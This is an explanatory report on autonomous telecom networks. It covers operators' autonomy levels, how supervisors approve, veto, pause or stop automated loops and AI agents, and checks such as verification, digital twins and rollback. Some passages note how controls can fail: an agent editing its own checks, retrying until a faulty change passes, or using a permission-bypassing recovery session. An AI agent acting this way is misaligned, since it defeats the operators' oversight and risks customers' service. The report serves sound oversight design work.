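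Telefónica counts the use cases that reach level 4, and it finished 2025 with 12 across Spain, Brazil and Germany, all in full operation, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026). One of them, Fractal, creates network capacity in Brazil. The company's wider list of projects includes software that plans fibre investment in Spain and software that diagnoses and resolves problems in the Spanish IP network and Brazil's 5G core. A count of use cases doesn't show how much their risks differ. People can correct a poor investment plan before anyone lays the fibre, but a wrong repair in the core could affect customers across the country within minutes.

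Telefónica's targets are broader than its current use cases, because the programme covers every part of the network and all work from design to operations. It wants to average level 3.75 by 2028 and reach level 4 by 2030. According to TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking*, the 2030 goal applies to Spain, Brazil and Germany. If all work were weighted equally, an operator could average 3.75 with seven eighths of its work at level 4 and one eighth at level 2. The average would matter less than whether that eighth consisted of the riskiest decisions or just the hardest to automate.

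China Mobile, which has just over a billion mobile subscribers, has delegated to AI on the largest scale. It worked with Huawei to develop AI agents and co-pilots for its operations centres, according to TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center*. A co-pilot normally advises an engineer, while an agent may act by itself, so the "level 4" label for an operations centre does not show which actions needed approval. The accounts of Telefónica, Verizon and China Mobile are no clearer than T-Mobile's about who could stop the software once it had started.

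### Savings and safety

China Mobile says that reaching level 4 in its operations centres cut the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30 per cent, and the staff effort needed for back-office maintenance by over 30 per cent. These are the operator's own figures, reported by TM Forum, an association that promotes autonomous networks. They come without a comparison group, so new equipment or a reorganisation of staff could have produced part of the improvement. In Telkomsel's trial in eastern Indonesia, repair times fell by 6 per cent and lost wireless traffic by 12.6 per cent, but the published summary mentions no comparison region either. Operators usually introduce software region by region, so they could fairly easily compare regions that have it with regions that don't yet.

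A shorter average repair time can also hide a lack of progress on serious faults. Suppose that 90 of every 100 faults take an hour to repair and the other ten, the serious ones, take ten hours, for an average of 114 minutes. If software cuts the easy repairs to twenty minutes and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 78 minutes, a reduction of nearly a third. Customers affected by serious faults would still wait as long as before, and might wait longer if the operator had used the savings to cut the staff who handle those faults.

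In 2025, China Mobile reported 80 per cent fewer major network faults as it approached level 4 in several domains, according to Fierce Network. This figure bears more directly on safety, and it would be a strong argument for delegation if automation caused most of the fall. However, the announcement doesn't give a starting figure or define a major fault. It also doesn't separate faults that the software prevented from any that it caused, and a supervisor would need to know how many it caused to decide how much authority to allow.

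Better measurements have begun to appear. In November 2026, China Unicom completed an assessment of its core network's autonomy using live data. *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (PR Newswire, 2026) describes it as the first commercial assessment of its kind. Testers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology examined how the operator's system handled faults in its 5G core, and TM Forum then validated the results. The operator scored 3.8. The testers also found that 98.3 per cent of the system's diagnoses succeeded, so about 17 in every 1,000 failed. The success rate, unlike the score, measures performance. The announcement does not state how many of the failures led to a wrong repair, or whether a person caught them first.

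## How can a person intervene in an automated loop?

A supervisor can catch a wrong repair only if the operator has provided a way to see it in advance, stop it or undo it. Under ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation* (2021), a specification for managing closed loops, people are expected to set a loop's goals, watch its performance, and approve or reject some of its actions.

Suppose software in the NOC concludes that a faulty update has disabled fifty base stations, and plans to restore the previous version on all of them. The operator could involve a person in six ways, listed here from the one that binds every action to the one that comes after any damage:

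| Form | What the supervisor sees | What the system does meanwhile | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | The rules, before the loop starts | Acts within the rules and holds back or passes on anything else | The rules still apply |
| Approval of each action | The proposed rollback and the reasons for it | Waits | The stations keep the faulty software |
| Veto window | The proposed rollback and a deadline | Waits until the deadline | The rollback goes ahead |
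| Supervision with alarms | Live measurements, and an alarm if one looks wrong | Keeps acting | It keeps acting |
| Stop command | Whatever prompted the decision to stop | Acts until the command arrives | It keeps acting |
| Review afterwards | A record of the rollback and its results | Has already acted | The change stays |

Limits work however fast a loop runs because they don't require a person to be watching. A 3GPP specification that ETSI published in October 2025 lets an operator allow a loop to act only under stated conditions, such as when performance has crossed a threshold or the loop's confidence in its decision is high enough. Otherwise, the loop can notify a supervisor of the decision it has not carried out. Operators can also rule out particular actions. Workshop slides from 3GPP (2025) mention a "disallowed list", and ETSI's 2021 specification has a service that disables individual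 actions or permits them only under certain conditions, such as when network usage is above 80 per cent. For the fifty stations, a limit might be three rollbacks an hour.

Limits help only if someone foresees the problem. It is also easier to restrict where a loop acts than where its effects appear. In one of 3GPP's examples, a loop changes a setting in cell A that is expected to affect cells A to D, but the change also affects cells E and F, so a rule about cell A would not protect customers in cell F.

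If a supervisor doesn't respond to a proposed repair, an approval system holds it, while a veto system carries it out when the window closes. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 proposed repairs are right, and a busy supervisor misses one request in ten but judges the rest correctly. Requiring approval then delays 95 good repairs, while a veto window lets five bad ones through. Approval is the better choice only if a bad repair does more than 19 times as much harm as a delayed good one. That may well be true of the core's subscriber database, but it probably isn't true of a single rural base station that is already down. A veto window also has to be long enough for the supervisor to review the proposal. If reading the logs takes fifteen minutes, a ten-minute window delays the repair without giving anyone a real chance to object.

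When a supervisor relies on alarms, the system acts without waiting for approval, so the supervisor learns of a problem only if someone chose the right measurements. A congestion alarm, for example, would not go off if calls dropped for another reason.

Reviewing a loop's actions afterwards can still change what it does next. ETSI's 2021 specification requires a log of every loop's actions. The 3GPP specification from ETSI lets a supervisor grade an action, for example from 0 (never to be repeated) to 10. The supervisor can also ask the loop to revoke a change, and can bar it from altering a particular piece of equipment again. The loop doesn't wait for this feedback, so an emergency call could fail before the loop revokes a change, and restoring the old settings wouldn't undo that.

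### A pause point between decision and execution

ETSI's 2021 specification describes one mechanism that can provide either approval or a veto. A pause point is a place in the loop, usually chosen by its designers, where the work can halt until someone releases it. For the fifty base stations, the most useful place is just before the commands go out:

monitoring → analysis → decision → **pause point** → execution

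The supervisor would use it in four steps:

1. **Enabling the pause point.** The supervisor switches it on through the management system. A time limit is optional, and whoever sets one also chooses whether the loop continues or stops when time runs out.
2. **Receiving notice.** The decision stage produces an action plan to restore the old software on fifty stations. In ETSI's sample design, the messaging system that connects the stages holds the plan back and notifies whoever enabled the pause point.
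3. **Managing the action plan.** The supervisor can read the plan and change it, perhaps cutting the fifty stations to one as a trial.
4. **Continuing.** The supervisor releases the plan to the execution stage, or stops it there.

A single setting therefore determines what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. The pause point is a veto window if the loop continues when time runs out, and an approval gate if the loop stops or there is no time limit. An operator could switch between the two without changing anything else the supervisor sees, so anyone who audits a loop should check this setting first.

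The position of the pause point also matters. ETSI's example puts it after analysis, when the supervisor would see the diagnosis but not the remedy. That would help if the main worry were that the software had blamed the wrong update. A pause after the decision stage would give the supervisor a specific plan to judge, but the supervisor might then check only the plan and take the diagnosis for granted.

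A pause holds back one piece of work, but the network keeps changing. If the supervisor releases the plan an hour later, engineers may already have repaired some of the stations by hand. ETSI's list of functions for this service does not include checking that a plan is still valid, so an operator would have to add that step.

ETSI includes an optional command to pause a loop as soon as possible, but it takes effect only at the next pause point. If the rollback commands have already gone out, there may be no pause point left, so the command may come too late.

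Other services in the specification let authorised users start, stop or permanently remove a whole loop, and change its goals. While the loop is running, they can only choose among goals its designers prepared earlier or adjust the values in the current one. A night-shift supervisor could lower the station cell's target from 80 per cent of capacity to 70, but couldn't add a goal about dropped calls unless the designers had prepared one.

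Operators can't assume that every loop they buy offers these controls. ETSI doesn't require a pause service to be visible outside the part of the management system that provides it, and it lets suppliers decide how ready-made loops work internally. It also gives the controls to any "authorized" party, which can be other software. Operators that want a person to have these controls have to arrange that themselves.

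### From an AI agent's advice to a live change

An AI agent's proposals are harder to review than those of a loop with fixed rules, because the supervisor can't look up the rule behind them. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a process for handling such proposals, with a person involved near the end. The document is an Internet-Draft from July 2026, written for discussion in a research group. It is not a standard and expires in January 2027.

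Suppose the agent's task is to relieve a congested link. The proposal would go through six stages:

1. **Telemetry.** The system collects measurements and settings from the network's devices. Raw data often lacks any explanation of its fields, so software adds descriptions from manuals and from the devices' data models. Without them, the language model could misread a value.
2. **Recommendation.** The agent looks up the operator's own documents and proposes to send some of the traffic by another route. It supplies the new configuration, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the main reasons for the change, such as long delays on the current route.
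3. **Syntax check.** Software compares the configuration with the formal description of what the device accepts. If the configuration fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. No one sees a proposal until it passes.
4. **Access control.** Each agent has its own user account, with a list of what it may create, read, update, delete or execute on particular devices. The system blocks anything else.
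5. **Operator audit.** "Operator" here means the engineer. The supervisor checks the proposal against the goal, the company's policies and regulations, and looks for security problems. The system can also show what it expects to happen if nobody acts, such as a certain rise in lost data. The supervisor then approves, modifies, rejects or defers the change.
6. **Execution.** After approval, the existing management system applies the change.

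The two automatic checks confirm that the device would accept the command and that the agent is allowed to issue it. They do not establish whether the change is wise, which is a question for more demanding verification tools. For example, the new route might cross a link that a maintenance crew plans to disconnect at midnight. Cui and colleagues want a person in the loop partly because the agent's data may not include planned maintenance or exceptions for particular customers.

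The audit record is meant to let investigators reconstruct the decision. It contains the time, the agent's identity, the supervisor's decision, the type of operation and the command that finally ran. The system must also keep what the agent produced and what it worked from, including the input data, the retrieved documents and the choice of model. The record also includes a risk class, which can reflect how much of the network the change affects, how confident the agent was and how often past changes had to be rolled back.

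The data format at the end of Cui and colleagues' draft does not yet include all of this. It allows a supervisor to approve, modify or reject, but not to defer, and it has no fields for the final command, the type of operation or the risk class. A system that followed only the format would not record some of the facts an investigator would want most.

The draft doesn't cover unanswered requests either. A proposal that nobody reviews presumably stays in the queue, because execution follows approval, but the draft doesn't set a deadline or name a second person to ask. For the congested link, the delay could mean hours of poor service. The draft also gives humans final approval over "high-impact changes" without saying which changes count as high-impact.

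### Stopping an agent halfway

Approval comes before an action, but a supervisor may notice a problem only after the work has begun. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes "control", which sets an agent's boundaries in advance, from "intervention", an emergency response when something goes wrong. This is also an Internet-Draft from July 2026, but it is at an earlier stage, since it describes a problem and does not yet propose a solution.

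Wu finds that most ways of stopping an agent come from ordinary computing. Engineers can kill its process, cancel its access keys, suspend its account or block its connection. These methods can work, but killing the process doesn't save the agent's place in the task, leaves no record of what it was doing, and can't stop one type of action while allowing the rest.

Suppose the agent has restored twenty of the fifty base stations and is halfway through the next when the supervisor kills it. The network now has a mix of software versions, one station is in an unknown state, and the agent's list of finished work may be lost. The supervisor has to investigate before anyone can safely continue the rollback. A better stop command would make the agent finish or undo its work on the current station, save the list and refuse further work. Wu would like a range of such responses, from redirecting an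 agent or narrowing its scope to suspending a task, rolling it back or ending it.

Some software for building agents, such as LangGraph, can already pause an agent, ask a person for guidance and then resume. But developers have to write the pause into the agent's code, and a supervisor can't trigger it from outside. Wu finds no standard interface that lets an outside authority order any agent to stop and be sure it will respond. An operator with agents from five suppliers might therefore need five different ways to stop them, and staff would have to remember the right one during an outage.

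Monitoring has a similar gap. According to Wu, OpenTelemetry, the most common standard for tracing what software does, can't mark a step as high-risk, suspended and awaiting approval. A supervisor who relied on it might not be able to tell a paused agent from a slow one.

Wu also points out that individually acceptable steps can add up to something harmful. An agent that moves traffic off one link after another may make ten reasonable changes and leave a city with a single connection. A supervisor who approves each step separately might not notice this. Wu prefers human review between stages of the work, when the supervisor can see a complete plan with an assessment of its risks. The supervisor also receives fewer requests this way and can give each one more attention.

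### When the loop is faster than the person

Any form of intervention that waits for an answer assumes there is time for one. Network loops run at very different speeds:

| Work | Typical timescale | Intervention that can keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Radio scheduling: choosing which phones send and receive next | A millisecond or less | Limits set beforehand |
| Load balancing between cells | Seconds to minutes | Limits, alarms and a stop command |
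| Tuning handovers, coverage or energy use | Minutes to hours | Also a veto window, or approval of unusual changes |
| Planning new sites and capacity | Days to months | Approval of each decision |

A person can't approve or veto the individual decisions of a radio scheduler that works in one-millisecond steps. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they have to read something first. The scheduler makes 250 rounds of decisions in that quarter of a second. ETSI's pause points wouldn't help, because ETSI excludes loops that run entirely inside a piece of equipment. Engineers can still set the scheduler's priorities and limits, test it before use, and later study its results in bulk or switch to different settings.

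For slower loops, the number of decisions can be a bigger obstacle than their speed. Suppose a network has 60,000 cells, each with a loop that runs every five minutes and proposes a change once in every hundred cycles. That makes 7,200 proposals an hour. If each takes two minutes to review, the operator needs 240 supervisors on duty at all times. One supervisor could still easily approve every change to a single cell, such as one beside a railway station, because its loop would propose a change only about once every eight hours.

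The supervisor also has to wait to see the effects of a change. According to the 3GPP specification from ETSI, the results of load balancing appear within seconds, but those of a handover decision can take several minutes. If a loop adjusts handovers every minute, it makes several more changes before anyone can tell whether the first one helped. Supervision with alarms works much better if the loop has to wait for the effects of one change before it makes the next.

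Operators can get around the speed problem by putting people in charge of a slower loop that governs the fast ones. ETSI's 2021 specification allows a higher loop to set goals and policies for lower loops, which escalate problems when they can't meet their goals. A supervisor could then approve one policy change a day instead of thousands of adjustments. The policy is still a limit set beforehand, but a person reviews it regularly.

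A loop that passes a problem up may send it to another machine rather than a person. In 3GPP's scheme, a loop hands over a decision when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the recipient can be another loop with a wider view or a larger AI model. In an example from ETSI's 2026 study of autonomy, an agent that can't repair a fault in its own part of the network reports it to a second agent, which coordinates work across several parts. That may be the best way to find the cause, but the operator needs to decide at what point the problem reaches a person. 3GPP also lets each supplier decide how to calculate confidence. A score of 8 out of 10 could mean a reliable decision from one loop and a doubtful one from another, so the same threshold would not protect the operator equally well in both cases.

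### Why two supervised loops can still conflict

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can approve a change that another loop is about to undo. The 3GPP specification from ETSI describes two loops that adjust the same setting on a base station, an offset that controls how soon phones move to a neighbouring cell. One loop is meant to keep handover failures below 2 per cent, so it makes phones wait a little longer. The other is meant to keep the load below 80 per cent, so it makes them leave a little earlier. The loops can keep reversing each other's changes indefinitely.

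If two loops have separate supervisors, each supervisor sees a sensible adjustment within the agreed limits. The fault comes from the two adjustments combined, and the supervisors may not be able to see that combination.

Conflicts between loops are harder to spot when the loops adjust different settings. A loop that tilts an antenna downwards to reduce interference also changes where phones lose the signal, which can spoil handovers that another loop has just tuned. To find the conflict, someone would have to notice that the two loops' results rise and fall together, because comparing their lists of changes would not reveal it.

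Engineers can coordinate the loops before they run by giving them separate areas or settings to control and by fixing the order in which they work. Handover tuning, for example, should follow energy saving, because there is little point in tuning handovers to a cell that is about to be switched off.

Once the loops are running, a coordinating service can compare their plans before any of them acts. In ETSI's 2021 specification, this service checks which equipment each plan would change and when, warns of conflicts, and can recommend the best combination. If two loops still try to change the same equipment at once, the operator can let the higher-priority loop go first. After a change, 3GPP would have other affected loops report how it affected them, so that the first loop can undo it or avoid repeating it.

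3GPP considers three ways to coordinate automated loops. Loops could negotiate directly with one another, but the number of messages might overload the system. A central coordinator could carry out every action, but that would give it too much responsibility. 3GPP recommends the third option, in which the coordinator settles conflicts and each loop carries out its own decisions.

People still need to judge whether the loop with the higher priority should win. If energy saving ranks above congestion on an ordinary night, it may also do so on the night of a major accident, unless somebody has planned for that. ETSI's 2021 specification also left for later work most of the tools for coordination after a change.

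3GPP also allows a loop that has consistently made good large changes to act without further coordination once it is trusted enough. A good record is a reasonable basis for more freedom, but it comes mostly from normal conditions. Operators would be wise to withdraw the exemption when the loop's software changes or when the network faces conditions the loop has never handled.

When two loops conflict, the coordinator is a better place for a supervisor than either loop, because both plans pass through it. 3GPP allows operators to build the coordinator as a closed loop, so it could have its own pause point. A supervisor there would see both proposed changes to the handover setting and could decide which goal matters more before either loop acted.

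## What can machines check before a change goes live?

Software can check far more changes than a supervisor can, but each kind of check catches only certain errors. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a change that shows how these checks differ. A large cloud provider wanted traffic from region A of its network to reach region D without passing through region B, and its engineers needed four attempts over three weeks.

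In the first attempt, the engineers configured routers in region A to accept a shorter route. No traffic moved, because routers in region B advertised the old route with a higher priority, which the engineers for region A didn't know. In the second, they raised the priority of the new route and lowered that of the old one. The traffic moved, but a typo in region B diverted other traffic as well. In the third, they fixed the typo, then noticed that the traffic they meant to move was still passing through part of region B because of an old mistake in the link costs. This had also happened in the second attempt, but they had missed it among the other differences. The fourth attempt worked.

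The engineers found these mistakes by hand, comparing simulated routes before and after each change. Suppose instead that an AI agent had written the four versions and the operator had relied on automated checks.

### Separating the proposal from its execution

Zhang and colleagues recommend a design in which the agent writes the change but does not decide whether it runs. The agent produces a "proposal artifact", such as new router settings with a rollout plan, which people and software can inspect. A person or an established approval system keeps "commit authority", the power to approve the proposal for the live network. The change reaches that network through "governed execution", which includes checks, authorisation, monitoring, rollback and a record of what happened. The operator's existing controllers apply the change.

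The proposal for the routing change would state which traffic should move, what data the agent relied on, which assumptions still need testing and when to reverse the change.

Systems differ in what they require before making a change. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experimental agent OSS-GPT needs a person to validate any operation that creates, updates or deletes a service. Confucius, which has been in production for two years, verifies and validates a workflow before any step that may change the network.

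The separation protects the network only if the checks are independent of the agent. An agent that could edit the rules or choose which tests to run would in effect approve its own work. Even with independent checks, repeated attempts raise the chance that a faulty change gets through. If each faulty version has a 2 per cent chance of passing, an agent that submits twenty of them has about a one in three chance of getting at least one approved. Operators can limit this risk by capping the number of attempts and passing the problem to a person when the agent reaches the cap.

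### Are the settings valid and permitted?

Schema validation checks that a device would accept the new settings. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, 2011) specifies a standard way for the device to run this check before it applies a change. Validation can catch missing values and references to things that don't exist, although the standard guarantees only a syntax check. It would catch the typo in region B if the typo named a rule that didn't exist, but not if it named the wrong existing rule. The first version of the routing change would also pass, because it was valid even though it didn't work.

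*Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines the standard permission rules for devices that use NETCONF. An agent with write access only to region A could not have put a typo into region B, but it could still have submitted the ineffective first version.

The permission rules have two gaps that matter for agents. First, they don't require permission for settings that change as a side effect. If a device offers two mutually exclusive options, an agent that selects one can delete the settings for the other, even if it doesn't have permission to delete them directly. Second, the standard allows an emergency recovery session that bypasses every rule. Engineers need this when the rules themselves are broken, but an agent with access to it would have no permission limits.

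Policy rules cover the operator's own practices, such as forbidding changes to the core during the day. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, suggest adding a risk score for each proposed change, Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α·Blast(Δ) + β·Novelty(Δ) + γ·(1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could disrupt, Novelty measures how much the change differs from those known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the settings it affects. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ and blocks any change whose score exceeds a limit.

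Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.45. A routing change with a blast radius of 0.3, novelty of 0.5 and coverage of 0.2 scores 0.51, so the system blocks it. If better tests raise coverage to 0.6, the score falls to 0.39 and the change can proceed. But a familiar, fully tested change that affects every customer scores only 0.40 and also passes. A separate ceiling on blast radius would prevent low novelty and high coverage from offsetting the largest danger.

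### Proving where traffic will go

Formal verification tests the effect of the settings across the network. The software models how each device would forward traffic, then checks whether a property holds for all the traffic it covers. Batfish, one such tool, can analyse networks of thousands of devices within minutes, as Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*.

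Bilal and colleagues define four common properties for a network in state x, with traffic of class c starting at s:

- **Reachₓ(s, t, c):** the traffic arrives at t without being lost or caught in a loop.
- **Isolateₓ(s, t, c) = ¬Reachₓ(s, t, c):** the traffic does not reach t.
- **Waypointₓ(s, t, w, c):** the traffic reaches t and passes through w, such as a firewall, on the way.
- **LoopFreeₓ(s, c):** the traffic never visits the same device twice.

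A verifier applies these definitions literally. Traffic stuck in a loop never reaches its destination, so it satisfies the isolation property even though the network is broken. Engineers therefore also have to specify that traffic must not loop.

In the cloud provider's case, traffic from region A apparently reached region D in all four versions, so a reachability check would have passed every one. A rule that this traffic must avoid region B would have rejected the first three, but it would not have revealed that the second also diverted other traffic. To find that with an ordinary verifier, engineers would have had to specify the correct route for all other traffic, and the network had about a million classes of traffic.

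Xu and colleagues' tool, Rela, avoids this by comparing the network before and after the change. Engineers specify which traffic should move and require everything else to stay the same. The specification for the routing change took about ten lines, although the change moved more than 100,000 flows. The team also tested Rela on seven months of complex, high-risk changes to a backbone with over 1,000 routers. In that test, 93 per cent of the specifications needed fewer than ten terms, and the tool finished 80 per cent of its checks within 20 minutes. An experienced engineer can review only tens of traffic classes a day by hand, while some changes produce more than 10,000 differences. These results are good evidence that the method is practical, but they don't measure how many outages it would prevent.

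Even a short specification can be ambiguous. "Move this traffic to the new route" might mean using every available path between two groups of routers, or any one of them. Bilal and colleagues would require an agent to ask for clarification if two changes pass all the checks but send some traffic along different paths.

Rela also doesn't check whether a correct path has enough capacity. The verifier's model of the devices can be wrong too. *Validating the validator* (2020) acknowledges that Batfish's models are not guaranteed to be perfect. Batfish's developers compare its predictions with the state of the real network when they first model it and periodically afterwards.

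Timing adds another difficulty, because routers don't all change at once. If one adopts the new route before its neighbour, the neighbour may send the traffic straight back. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the properties to hold throughout a rollout lasting from time 0 to T:

I(xₜ) = 1 for every t from 0 to T

Here xₜ is the state of the network at time t, and I equals 1 when all the required properties hold. A change to ten routers can produce 1,024 combinations of old and new settings. If the operator updates the routers one at a time in a fixed order, only eleven of those combinations can occur, so the rollout is much easier to verify.

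### Trying the change on a digital twin

A network digital twin can test for problems that a path check misses, such as congestion. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture*, a working draft by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), proposes using one to simulate routing protocols, traffic and performance before a change. For example, the twin might show that the new route from region A would be congested during the evening peak. Acting on the results still carries risk, although the draft describes the testing itself as risk-free.

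For example, the twin may be out of date. Suppose it last copied the network at 5:00, a fibre breaks at 5:10 and the agent runs its test at 5:15. The change could pass because the twin still sends traffic over the broken link. Zhang and colleagues warn that using a twin without considering the network's actual condition can give false reassurance.

*Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) recommends tracking a digital twin's accuracy, how often it receives updates, and its age (the time since the last update). Constant updates can congest the network the twin describes, as *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network* (2025) points out. An operator could instead set a maximum age for each kind of change and reject test results from an older twin.

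Engineers can measure the twin's accuracy by running the same test on it and the real network at the same time. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) has them choose the measurements, the acceptable errors and the rules for excluding failed runs in advance, then compare the full range of results. Looking only at typical delays could hide the rare long ones that disrupt phone calls. A close match in light traffic is also weak evidence that the twin will be accurate in heavy traffic.

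An accurate prediction isn't enough to approve a change. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) distinguish what an action is likely to do from whether the system should allow it under current conditions. They argue that an approval depends on assumptions, such as spare capacity on the new route, and may become invalid when those assumptions change. The fibre break at 5:10 should therefore trigger a new check even if the agent tested the change at 5:05.

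### Releasing the change and taking it back

The operator can next move a small share of the traffic and watch the results. This can reveal faults in real equipment that the models left out, but it may miss problems that depend on volume. Suppose the new route has room for 20 gigabits per second and the traffic totals 50. Moving a tenth uses only 5, so customers notice nothing, but moving all of it overloads the route. The operator therefore has to monitor remaining capacity at each stage as well as quality of service.

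A release to a few machines can also cause widespread problems if those machines send data to a central system. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to some of the regional programs that report a network's available capacity. After the update, these programs sent incomplete reports, so the central controller planned as if about a third of the capacity didn't exist.

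If monitoring shows a problem, the operator needs a way back. NETCONF has an option called a "confirmed commit", which makes rollback automatic:

1. The management system applies the new settings provisionally.
2. It checks that the traffic has moved and that service remains normal.
3. If all is well, it sends a second command to confirm the change.
4. If the device receives no confirmation within ten minutes, the default limit, it restores its previous settings.

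The device also restores its previous settings if it restarts or, unless the system is configured otherwise, if the management session ends. It can therefore recover even if the change has cut it off from the management system.

The automatic protection ends once the system confirms the change. If the new route fails at the next evening peak, engineers need an ordinary rollback, and without a separate connection they may have to send it over the network that has just failed. Each device also runs its own timer, so if one router misses the confirmation, the network could end up with a mixture of settings that nobody tested.

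Restoring old settings can also remove other people's changes. Enns strongly advises locking shared configurations to prevent this, although a lock can delay an urgent repair by another team.

Some changes have no simple rollback. Bilal and colleagues class broad policy changes and changes to a database's structure as high-risk. If an upgrade converts the core's subscriber records to a new format, the old software may not be able to read them. Restoring an earlier copy of the database would lose any updates made since. The operator would have to plan and test a way to recover the data before starting the upgrade.

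### When the checks start from wrong data

A change can pass every check and still fail if the checks rely on inaccurate data about the network. Krentsel and colleagues studied all the major outages on a large cloud network between 2019 and 2024 and found that more than a third resulted from incorrect inputs to the central controller. Existing sanity checks tested mainly for impossible inputs, such as a region with no capacity at all, so they missed incorrect inputs that seemed plausible.

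The CrossCheck system compares the controller's inputs with measurements that ought to agree. The data leaving one end of a link should match the data arriving at the other, and the reported demand between two cities should match the traffic on the routers between them. A faulty counter causes a mismatch in one place, but a wrong estimate of demand causes mismatches along whole routes.

CrossCheck monitored a live network for four weeks without controlling traffic. It raised no false alarms and detected the one known incorrect input. In simulations, it found every case in which demand was wrong by 5 per cent or more, and raised no false alarms even with 30 per cent of the measurements missing or corrupted. One real incident is too few to estimate how often it would miss an error. The lack of false alarms is stronger evidence because, with a decision every five minutes, even a 1 per cent false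 alarm rate would produce about three a day.

Deliberately falsified measurements are a harder problem because they can mislead the verifier, the twin and the monitoring system together if all three rely on the same data. Bilal and colleagues recommend comparing independent sources, recording where data came from and refusing to act when the evidence is too weak. Checks like CrossCheck's should help, but a consistent set of false readings would be harder to detect than a random fault.

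### A contract for each degree of autonomy

These checks need to become stricter as an agent gains authority. Bilal and colleagues set out what each degree of autonomy, k, should require in an "operational assurance contract":

Cₖ = (Tₖ, Rₖ, Gₖ, Uₖ, Bₖ)

Tₖ is the set of permitted tools, which they divide into tools for reading, proposing and executing. The other four parts are the required evidence, the gates, the duties for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets. The table fills in the contract for the lowest and highest of their four degrees:

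| Part | Read-only assistant | Self-healing loop |
|---|---|---|
| **T: tools** | Search, summaries and suggested queries; no tools for proposing or executing changes | Continuous monitoring and a narrow set of actions |
| **R: evidence** | Sources for each observation, with their age where available | A continuous record of the network's state, the trigger for each action and proof of recovery |
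| **G: gates** | Removal of sensitive data, required citations and limits on the rate of requests | Strict limits on actions, continuous monitors, automatic rollback and periodic audits |
| **U: rollout, rollback and audit** | A record of its searches and an incident summary; no rollout duties | A signed log of actions, a record of rollbacks and scheduled audits of repeated actions |
| **B: budgets and measures of success** | A limited number of tool calls, few false citations and faster access to evidence | Limits on the frequency and risk of actions, faster repairs and stable long-term behaviour |

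Between these two, an "analyst" can run diagnostic tools but must look for evidence against its own explanation. A "planner-executor" can propose changes and carry out approved kinds of action, with a staged rollout and a rollback plan. The planner-executor would handle the routing change, and the supervisor would receive the change, its preconditions, required checks, trial plan, rollback triggers and links to the evidence.

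Before any action a runs, the system applies a gate that the agent cannot bypass:

gₖ(a, E, Π, I) = 1

E is the evidence collected, Π is the operator's policies and I is the required network properties. The gate returns 1 if the action satisfies them all and 0 otherwise. To fulfil the whole contract, the agent must also stay within its budget and follow the duties in Uₖ.

The operator has to supply the actual limits. If a loop restores old software on faulty base stations, the operator might let it repair one station at a time and no more than three an hour. The operator might also require two independent alarms and a saved copy of the old software before each repair, and have the loop call an engineer if service doesn't return within five minutes. A loop could meet all these conditions and still restore the same station every week because the station's hardware was failing. The audit of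 repeated actions should reveal that.

The contract is a proposed template, and Bilal and colleagues don't claim that anyone has implemented or tested every part at every degree of autonomy. Their survey also found less complete evidence for agents that change networks than for those that only read data.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Testing each action on a twin may be too slow for a fast loop that learns as it runs. Runtime assurance instead monitors the loop in operation and replaces it when necessary. Belter and Głąbowski trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which came from safety-critical systems. Simplex has an advanced controller, a simpler safety controller and a mechanism for switching between them. In a later version, Neural Simplex, the advanced controller is a neural network, and engineers have verified the safety controller.

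At the busy cell beside the railway station, a learned controller could adjust the handover threshold, and the safety controller would return to settings that engineers had already tested. Suppose the dropped-call rate must stay below 2 per cent, can rise by 0.1 percentage points a minute, and can keep rising for five minutes after the safety controller takes over. The safety controller then has to take over before the rate reaches 1.5 per cent. If the rate can rise faster, the system needs a larger margin, which leaves the learned controller less room to improve on the tested settings.

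This approach works even if engineers can't explain the learned controller's decisions. They do have to define and measure the safe region, and know that the simpler controller can keep the network inside it.

The last condition is hard to guarantee in a network because other loops act on the same equipment. If an energy-saving loop has put the neighbouring cell to sleep, the old handover settings may no longer work. Belter and Głąbowski describe a distributed form of Simplex that gives each controller its own safeguard, but safety then depends on how the controllers interact.

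Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking the decision when an assumption changes. At the station, the fallback settings would depend on the neighbouring cell being active. If the system received a request to switch that cell off, it would refuse or first prepare a different fallback. Belter and Głąbowski offer an initial architecture and formal model but have not yet evaluated the approach experimentally.

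## How reliably do AI agents carry out network tasks?

AI agents answer most questions about telecom technology correctly, but in the harder public tests they find the full cause of a fault only about half the time. They write and apply configurations correctly in about a quarter to more than four fifths of tasks, depending on the network and on whether they can test their own work. Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these tests, so current agents may do better.

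The four kinds of work also carry different risks. An engineer can look up the right answer if an agent gets a question wrong, but if the agent applies the wrong command, customers may lose service before anyone has read its explanation.

### Answering questions

The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, ranks language models on telecom tasks. In the January 2026 scores from its *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 84.6 per cent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 83.6 per cent. Each score has a standard error of just over one percentage point, so the two models are effectively tied.

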